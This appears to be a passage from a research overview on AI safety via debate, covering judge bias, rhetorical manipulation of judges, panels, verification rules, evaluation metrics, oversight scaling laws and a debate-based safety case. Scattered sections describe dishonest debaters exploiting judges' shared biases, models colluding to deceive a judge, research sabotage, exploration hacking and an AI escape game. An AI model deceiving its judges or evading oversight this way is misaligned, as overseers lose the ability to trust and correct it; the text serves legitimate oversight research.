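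Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a much larger evaluation, in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, that full evaluation may give unsafe answers, so a shortcut that reproduces them accurately may be unsafe too. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias. He was particularly concerned about plans to use AI systems for safety research, since "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

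## What the judge does, and how judges go wrong

In the 2018 game, the judge reads the debate and says nothing until naming the winner. By 2022, Irving thought this was a mistake. He told Filan that "the human needs to talk", because people have to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood something.

### Letting the judge speak

Suppose Bob has quoted the engineer's advice to keep lorries over 7.5 tonnes off the bridge, but the judge thinks it is an old warning that the June inspection replaced. A silent judge would give Alice the win, and Bob would learn of the misunderstanding too late to correct it. If the judge says "I'm leaning towards Alice, because the bridge passed in June", Bob can point out that the flood came in August.

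Irving hoped that debaters would learn to ask for the judge's opinion before the verdict, without designers needing a special rule. An honest Alice who thinks she is winning has a reason to make sure, so she would ask the judge and change her approach if the answer revealed a misconception. Debaters who asked would win more often than those who waited, so training would reinforce the habit.

Filan had two worries about letting debaters question the judge. If questions carry no penalty, debaters will ask them constantly, so the designer has to penalize use of the judge's time. A dishonest debater would also learn from the answers what the judge believes, which might help it manipulate the judge. Irving replied that the benefits strongly outweigh the drawbacks. He would not feel very safe if a strong and malicious debater were harmless only because it understood people badly. He wanted safety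 to come from a game in which honesty is the best strategy, though he wasn't certain of achieving that.

Staying silent probably protects the judge less than it seems to, since Kenton and colleagues' Alice learned to fool her judge from its votes alone. But Irving's reply assumes that an honest debater gains at least as much from the judge's remarks as a liar does. That may not hold, because a liar who hears that the judge doubts one argument can switch to another, unless the protocol keeps the original rule that switching arguments counts as conceding.

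Letting the judge ask questions has shown little benefit in tests so far. Khan and colleagues' debates worked equally well without judge questions, but those debaters had no reinforcement learning to teach them when to ask for the judge's opinion. In the successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, the critic's first statement settled nearly all the verdicts, so later exchanges could change little. Questions may matter more to a judge who can't work out the answer alone, since Kenton and colleagues found that an extra reply helped only their weakened judge.

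Asking questions doesn't replace an opponent, either, because a judge has to know what to ask. Judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies often didn't, while an opponent who has read the story does.

### Judges who start with a belief

Many judges have an opinion before the debate starts. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published the largest set of experiments on this problem, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and for each one they wrote ten questions, one true general belief and one false general belief.

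For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with the false general belief, so they could see how often a debate corrected judges who were wrong and how often it misled judges who had been right.

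1. The participant chooses between a true and a false statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The participant reads a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defends one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.
3. The participant chooses again and gives a new confidence.

Nobody hid a text from the judges. The debaters' advantage was that they knew more about the subject.

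The 507 participants are the total across five experiments, so each row below covers only some of them. The two voting results come from a reanalysis of individual verdicts.

| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after the debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| One judge, debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
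| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Majority vote, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the ordinary debate with one judge and the two kinds of vote produced statistically significant improvements. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

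The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent probably overstates the effect of debate, because the debate group happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group. On final answers alone, the debate group led by about nine points, a gap that chance could fairly easily produce with roughly 100 people in each experiment. Even after debate, judges were wrong on more than two questions in five.

A developer could get more out of such judges by training only on their confident verdicts. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3 per cent of the verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0 per cent, and just 27.6 per cent of the verdicts met it. Training on confident verdicts would also give debaters a reason to make the judge confident as well as favourable,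 and Carro and colleagues' debaters had no training that could have taught them to do so.

In their earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues also divided judges by their prior beliefs, and debate helped both groups. Carro and colleagues found a larger gain, but their judges were less accurate before and after the debate. Each of their participants judged only one debate, so nothing carried over. The two experiments suggest that debate can move people away from a mistaken belief, at least when neither debater has trained to exploit it.

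Judges' prior knowledge may also make an oversight method look more effective than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. It found that the human evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Model judges with and without a planted belief

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, and the results varied by model. Without any planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a change that just missed statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

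The researchers then gave each model judge a general belief in its instructions, which was true for half the judges and false for the rest. Debate now helped GPT-4o (from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent). With Claude Sonnet 4, debate mostly strengthened the belief the judge had been given. Judges with the true belief improved from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent, while those with the false one dropped from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent.

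Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The model judges probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so those without a planted belief had little to learn. Those with a planted belief were wrong because of an instruction, not ignorance. Rahman and colleagues had found that model judges with assigned personas did better than people, whereas Carro and colleagues' instructed judges finished close to the human level. The instructions may explain some of this, since they told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it for a good enough reason. A model that kept its false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction. The results for judges without a planted belief are therefore a better guide to automated judging, but they are mixed too.

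### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

A debater can also gain votes by how it presents an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story. Both debaters had to keep to its facts but could interpret them differently.

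The researchers generated an ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways and left the other side's words unchanged.

- **Anchoring:** the debater changes where information appears, to exploit people's tendency to rely too much on what they hear first.
- **Verbosity:** the debater writes at greater length and adds another supporting reason.
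- **Fallacies:** the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses technical or legal language that adds nothing to the argument.

This produced 64 manipulated debates and 4 ordinary ones. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the culprit. Overall, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

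Taken separately, the four effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the manipulations worked as a group, but not which of them worked. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the verbose version included an extra reason, which may have persuaded some people on its merits.

Liu and colleagues also selected which manipulated debates to use. Six language models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and ordinary long or jargon-filled arguments may well have less effect. The selection is more reasonable if the aim is to simulate an attack, because a debater in training would also keep what works, though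 it would try far more variants than Liu and colleagues did and test them on the judge it had to convince.

The manipulations helped both honest and dishonest debaters. If both sides learned them equally well, the effects might roughly cancel, but the verdict would still depend partly on skill at manipulation.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so these figures compare two stories with two others. In both pairs, judges chose the first speaker about 60 per cent of the time, but with only four stories this could be a coincidence. Holding the same debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, is an easy precaution.

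Among 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation. Careful readers may be more likely both to notice physical evidence and to choose correctly, or the evidence may have been clearer in some stories than in others. But the finding does fit with Khan and colleagues' study, where judges reported relying mostly on quotations.

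### Panels of judges

A panel can correct one judge's mistakes only if the other judges don't make the same ones. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority of three is then right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of seven 87 per cent. If all the judges are wrong about the same 30 per cent of questions, a panel of any size stays at 70 per cent. If their errors are unrelated but each judge is wrong more often than right, voting lowers accuracy. Three independent judges with the 41.3 per cent accuracy of Carro and colleagues' first group would reach only 37 per cent.

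People share many sources of error. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons human judgements may be systematically wrong.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising an AI system concentrates its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In a debate, a dishonest debater who knows a weakness the judges on a panel share can choose claims that exploit it. The accompanying blog post adds that debate does not yet have a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

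*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) applies this concern to debates that break a claim into smaller ones. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce the danger. If the jurors share a bias, adding more of them would not correct the majority's error. Voudouris and colleagues also think a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just on average.

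Carro and colleagues got their best human result with weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Most of that rise came from the debate, since individual judges were already right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading one. A simple majority vote brought this to 62.5 per cent, whereas three judges of that quality with unrelated errors would reach about 67 per cent. Giving confident judges more weight brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent. This weighting helps only if confident judges are more often right, which was true here, but a debater could learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

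Letting people discuss the debate before they answered again did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

The panels of models show what happens when judges' errors are closely related. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven judges and planted the true belief in a bare majority of judges on half the panels and the false belief in a bare majority on the rest. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority vote was right only 53.8 per cent of the time. This is unsurprising, because half the panels started with a mistaken majority and debate seldom changed this model's beliefs. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

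Discussion led the copies to conform. In panels of seven, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. Forcing three copies to agree was even worse, cutting their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

Mixed panels, whose seven judges came from several model families and had different personas, did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Mistaken judges in the minority now adopted the right answer 27.8 per cent of the time, and correct ones abandoned it 11.1 per cent of the time. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so they can't say which mattered. They did not test voting in mixed panels. All the debaters defended assigned statements, so none looked for a weakness that the whole panel shared.

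### Instructions and checklists

Liu and colleagues propose that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counter-arguments before they decide. They borrow the idea from research on courts, where checklists have made judges' decisions more alike. But more consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate. If every judge overlooks the same fallacy, a checklist that doesn't mention it won't correct the error, and may make it harder to notice by removing the judges' other disagreements.

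An instruction works only if judges can avoid the mistake once someone draws their attention to it. Liu and colleagues' study provides a little evidence that they can. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may have been readier to call a side biased once they had rejected it. Only 30 per cent of participants identified the manipulated side, and only 11 per cent named the right kind of manipulation. Liu and colleagues note that generic warnings and labels on AI-written text have proved insufficient elsewhere. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would be more specific, but the study did not test that instruction.

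### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the judge's overall impression with a fixed rule. Its set-up has one model and one human verifier, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate, but a debate judge could use the same rule.

1. The model makes a claim.
2. The person chooses something to check and asks the model for the relevant details.
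3. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the evidence for the claim grows by an amount that depends on how hard the check is to pass.
5. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the allowed number of checks runs out first, the person rejects it.

Two numbers determine how strongly a passed check counts as evidence. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. Even if a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong, its chance of passing is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by this number.

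Suppose *q* is 50 per cent and *c* is 95 per cent. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525. To accept false claims at most 5 per cent of the time, the person waits until the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which takes five passes. Zhang and colleagues proved that this limit holds whatever the model says and however it adapts its answers to earlier checks.

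True claims can also fail these checks. If the person gets each check right only 95 per cent of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 77 per cent chance of passing all five, even when the model answers every question properly. At 99 per cent reliability, that chance rises to 95 per cent. More checks protect better against false claims, but they also tire the person and give a true claim more chances to fail.

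Smaller checks can still reduce a judge's errors. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication is an exact method, but a person may slip, and under their assumptions could accept a wrong product 6.2 per cent of the time. Five quick randomised tests with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3 per cent. These figures depend on assumed levels of mental effort, which the researchers did not measure in people. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which judges each saw a single step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

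The rule also needs checks that a false claim has a good chance of failing. Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the problem 1 time in 100. Even a person who makes no mistakes would need 299 random checks to reach the 5 per cent limit, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. A debate opponent who had found the clash could name the two sessions.

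Zhang and colleagues require the chance of a correct check to stay above *c* at every point, whatever the model has just said, but they allow the person's errors to be related from one check to the next. A shared or predictable weakness breaks this condition. If a particular wording always makes the person misread a time, the model can use that wording in every answer, and five passes then give no more assurance than one. The researchers make the same point about language models as checkers, since such models favour answers for their length or position.

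They also ran simulations with one model as the prover and another as the verifier, on two sets of very difficult questions. For some pairs of models, but not all, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the others. No people took part, so nobody yet knows how reliable human checkers would be.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the opposite assumption, that some of the judge's errors are systematic and nobody knows which questions they affect. It assumes only that the share of affected questions, ε, is small. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Before they begin, Bob marks the kinds of question on which he doesn't trust the judge, which together can make up at most a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may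 replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

When the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold despite errors on any share ε of the questions. An argument that depends on one fragile judgement loses, because Bob can mark that judgement. The errors can be correlated to any degree, as long as they are rare.

It is hard to specify the set of questions on which a judge's errors are "rare". People may be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may lead them to strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1 per cent. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this problem, but it is much harder to know that the judge is right about 99 per cent of those questions.

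Bob's list of marked questions could also be too large to write down. UK AISI suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead, much as in cross-examination. The copy says whether it would reject each question, and the system tests it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy would need to have considered a great many questions in advance, which may be impractical.

A reader of the proposal objected that Bob might defeat any argument this way. Only a tiny share of all possible questions bear on a given claim, so if Bob knows the claim when he chooses, he may be able to mark all of the relevant ones. The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could check a sample of the judge's answers. If that weren't possible, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful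 work and then lower it a little, though this wouldn't measure how often judges are wrong.

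## How debate designs are compared

Each kind of debate makes its own demands on debaters, judges and sources, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Design | Debaters | Judge | Sources | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | Roughly equal skill; the honest side can find the opponent's mistake | Knows enough to settle the last claim | None | A lie about a fact that the judge can't check |
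| With evidence | Can find the decisive passage | Can see what a passage does and doesn't support | Correct, and outside the debaters' control | Accurate but selective quotation, or a decisive document that nobody finds |
| With cross-examination | Copies that can't communicate; each side knows what the other knows | Treats a proven contradiction as decisive | None | An error that neither side can locate |
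| With added red teaming | An attacker that searches widely and sometimes succeeds | Can recognise a real failure | Test cases that resemble real use | False or exaggerated objections that the judge believes |
| Proposer and critic | A critic who is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers | Checks the critic's claims | The task and answer in full view | A critic who condemns correct answers |
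| Recursive, with proofs | The honest side can answer every sub-claim it relies on | Correct on the final sub-claim | A valid breakdown that survives a few mistakes | A true claim that loses because its argument is fragile |

One design can sometimes make up for another's weakness. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can define a term differently from one sub-claim to the next, and a judge who sees only the final sub-claim won't notice. Cross-examination penalizes this inconsistency, and Buhl and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, hope that a future protocol will combine it with prover-estimator debate.

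### What each measure misses

Most experiments report **judge accuracy**, but it depends heavily on what the judge already knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 79 per cent after debates, down from 85 per cent before them. Averages also hide differences between judges. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 84 per cent of human debates, but the better half were right at least 90 per cent of the time, and the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates.

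Experimenters who record judges' opinions before and after each session can also count how often a protocol misleads judges who were right at first, which final accuracy alone does not reveal. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate misled these judges less often than consultancy did.

**Error rates by class.** A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse for training, since rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward from good work. Reporting the two rates separately shows which error a design reduces. Both are needed, because a judge could avoid accepting any wrong answers by rejecting everything.

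Developers would use debate on future models, so they need to know whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. But these ratings measure success with a particular judge. The trend among today's models could reverse once debaters learn to exploit that judge.

**Stability under training.** Kenton and colleagues tracked this in their 2026 experiment with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the truth, 0 when they are unrelated to it and −1 when they are always wrong. If the judge accepts *a* correct answers and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong answers and *d* correct ones, then

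MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. Later in training, Alice is still right 70 times, but the judge now accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Alice's success rate has risen from 72 to 96 per cent, while the MCC has fallen to 0.20. Judge accuracy has fallen only from 84 to 72 per cent, so it shows the decline in judging less clearly than the MCC does.

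Calculating the MCC requires the true answers, which developers won't have for the tasks that most need oversight. A falling MCC also doesn't prove that the proposer is getting worse, since in Wells and colleagues' work the proposer improved while its judge got worse.

### How much does honesty pay?

A judge who always trusts an open consultant can look accurate without providing any oversight. To avoid this problem, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure of how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability *p*ₜ. In the other run, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability *p*𝒻. The agent score difference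 (ASD) is

ASD = ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*𝒻.

If the judge gives a truthful consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying consultant's answer 0.6, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The consultant therefore scores higher by being honest, but only slightly. The probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1.

A judge who picks the more likely answer would side with this consultant every time. The judge's accuracy would be 50 per cent if the experimenter assigned sides at random and 90 per cent if the consultant chose the correct side 90 per cent of the time. The ASD would be 0.29 in both cases. The ASD would be zero for a judge who believes everything completely.

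Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The logarithmic formula gives infinite values when the judge assigns a probability of zero, so they used a related scoring rule with a maximum ASD of 2.

| Protocol | What the judge receives | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | Arguments from both sides | 1.37 to 1.42 |
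| Unaided judge | Only the question and the two answers | 1.24 |
| Single argument | A case for one answer, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | A conversation with one consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the unaided judge was small. The unaided judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 81 per cent, and the judge of a debate with simultaneous turns gave it about 85 per cent.

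The poor result for consultancy is more surprising, since consultancy differs from the single argument mainly in letting the judge ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. This is a reason for caution about Irving's proposal that judges should talk, although the test involved one small model and no opponent to correct the consultant.

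They also measured each model's persuasiveness by averaging its scores for arguing the true and false answers. More persuasive models had a higher ASD in all four versions of debate, but consultancy showed no consistent trend.

The ASD also has limits. The models lied because the experimenters told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie differently. The ASD is also an average, so it can hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that later work examine the worst cases.

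### How the baseline changes the result

Zhang and colleagues point out that the well-known results in favour of debate come from comparisons with consultants who were assigned the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests also included "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chose which answer to defend. Open debate did worse than open consultancy when the judge could not see the source text.

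**One consultant or two.** *Confirmation Bias* identifies double consultancy as the strongest baseline in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, where it came within two percentage points of debate.

**Computing budgets.** Debate uses more computing power than a single answer, and a developer could use that power for something else, such as more drafts or a longer check by the judge. Training further complicates the comparison. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate runs, Alice shared each batch with Bob, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. After the same number of steps, Alice had therefore received much less training in a debate than without a critic. Comparing only peak accuracy avoids this problem but ignores the computing power used for the extra training. If human time is the scarcest resource, researchers should instead compare designs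 that give the judge the same amount to read.

Debate designs differ in what the judge lacks. Suppose the judge has to decide whether the bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries. If the judge lacks only information, Bob can supply it by quoting the sentence about the flood. If the judge has the measurements but no calculator, Bob can give the result of a calculation, and the judge has to trust it or redo it by hand. If the judge doesn't understand engineering, even the full report and a calculator may not be enough. Only the last case resembles supervising a system that reasons better than its judge, and success in the other two may not carry over to it.

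Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some of their debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have. But they designed the wrong answers around misunderstandings of the problem, such as subtracting the wrong number, because a debater with a calculator would rarely make an arithmetic mistake. The calculator may therefore have given the debaters little advantage over the judge.

### Is opposition necessary?

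Two experiments compared competition with cooperation and reached different conclusions.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the instructions given to debaters without changing the models. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read.

1. The researchers wrote 35 short instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception.
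2. Debaters following different instructions competed in a tournament.
3. The researchers discarded the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote new instructions based on the better half. One family worked in reverse, keeping the worst instructions as a control.
4. They repeated this for 20 generations.

In one version, an instruction scored well if it won debates, whether or not its side was right. In the other, pairs of instructions scored well if they led the judge to the correct answer. The researchers then compared accuracy on the questions used for selection with accuracy on new ones.

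The largest difference appeared with a 7-billion-parameter model and only three questions for selection. Instructions selected for truth did 11.7 percentage points worse on new questions than on the selection questions, while those selected for persuasion did 2.3 points better, a difference of 13.9 points between the two gaps. With 100 selection questions, the difference for the same model was only 0.6 points. Persuasion then had the better gap by about 3 points in the largest model, and truth by about 1.6 points in the middle one. Overall, persuasion had the better gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

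The large difference deserves little weight. With three questions, one more mistake changes accuracy by 33 points. The two versions also differed in more than their goal. One improved single instructions while the other improved pairs, and they used different prompts to write new instructions. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, although Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasion version often matched or exceeded the truth version's accuracy on new questions as well.

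Reedi and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.89) between an instruction's Elo rating and judge accuracy in a test with ten questions. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' result, but the test included deliberately bad instructions, which probably made the relationship look stronger. In another run, instructions based on logic led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Some of the deceptive instructions told the debater to boast of unmatched expertise and claim that everyone agreed. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

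Jiang, Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two expert models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each expert had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the crux, the premise or step that explains why they disagree. After each turn, an expert could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the discussion ended if they agreed. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

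| What the judge receives | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent cases | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *For comparison: the better expert's first answer* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did badly here. Tossing a coin to choose between the experts' two answers would have given 50 per cent accuracy, and hearing two independent cases helped the judge more than hearing the experts argue with each other. But disagreement resolution hardly tested the judge, because the experts nearly always reached agreement and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always accepting the better expert's first answer would have been slightly more accurate on average, though a developer might not know which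 expert was better.

Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weak ones find it easier to confirm an agreement. They tested this trend with only one pair of experts.

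The experiment assumes that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith. Jiang and colleagues say that both protocols are vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model, but cooperation may be more so. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86 per cent of its decisions, and in 36 per cent it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. A dishonest partner that refused to change its own answer could probably have persuaded it often. The judge would then have seen two experts agree on a false answer, whereas in a debate the judge would at least have heard the other side.

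### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to predict how well a weaker model could oversee a much stronger one. They compared debate with three other games. In the first, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In the second, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and its opponent tries to stop it. The third is the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer.

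"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" gave each model separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for defeating oversight. In debate, the judge was the overseer, and two copies of another model argued opposite answers. The paper plotted these ratings against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, which it used as a measure of general ability.

On TruthfulQA, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This makes sense when two copies of the same model argue, because extra skill helps both the honest side and the liar. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while a fourth showed little effect of ability on either role. Each set contained only 20 questions. The results were less favourable in the program game, where attackers gained much more from general ability than overseers did.

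Engels and colleagues used the fitted trends to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole chain has a 73 per cent chance. Adding steps narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but each added step is another chance of failure. The best number of steps depends on the game.

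For a total gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated the following chances of success:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50 per cent of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimate of 51.7 per cent is therefore barely better than no oversight.

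The estimate is also an extrapolation. The models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, and the calculation assumes that the same straight-line trends continue. It also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which would remove the main reason for the flat trend.

### What a developer would have to show

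A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The system works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out a paper. To rely on debate here, the developer would have to establish four claims.

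1. **Training has taught the debaters to play well.** Neither should be able to gain much by changing strategy. Falling returns from further training are some evidence of this, but a model might deliberately avoid good strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward falls sharply, Bob had been leaving strong replies unused.
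2. **Playing well leads to correct answers.** The share of wrong answers must stay below a known limit. This requires a protocol that can deal with obfuscated arguments and judges without large systematic errors.
3. **The system stays correct in use.** The developer would keep debating the system's answers and actions and training it on the verdicts, so that its error rate doesn't drift upwards.
4. **The remaining errors can't cause a disaster.** If the system takes 10,000 actions and 0.1 per cent are bad, there will be about 10 bad actions. This might be tolerable if sabotage takes 50, but not if it takes 5. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the system makes its errors wherever they do the most harm.

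Most debate experiments provide evidence for only part of the second claim. Even for that part, a judge's 88 per cent accuracy on stories doesn't establish a limit on a trained system's errors in research. To compare two designs for this purpose, researchers would have to train both systems until neither debater improved, measure their errors on realistic research questions, and check whether new opponents could still defeat them. They would also have to count unanswered questions, since a protocol that needs stable arguments isn't useful if most research questions lack them.

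Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with 2025 techniques. They had no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, and they expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. The sketch also covers only uses where a few errors are tolerable. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, retraining the system afterwards would be too late.

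### Testing evidence and red teaming together

Irving's two additions suggest a simple experiment with four conditions.

| | No added red teaming | Added red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence** | Debaters can only make arguments | Each debater also has a model that makes 1,000 attempts to find a fault in the opponent's case |
| **Evidence** | Debaters can show verified quotes | Debaters can show verified quotes, and the attacking models also search for passages that undermine the opponent's quotes |

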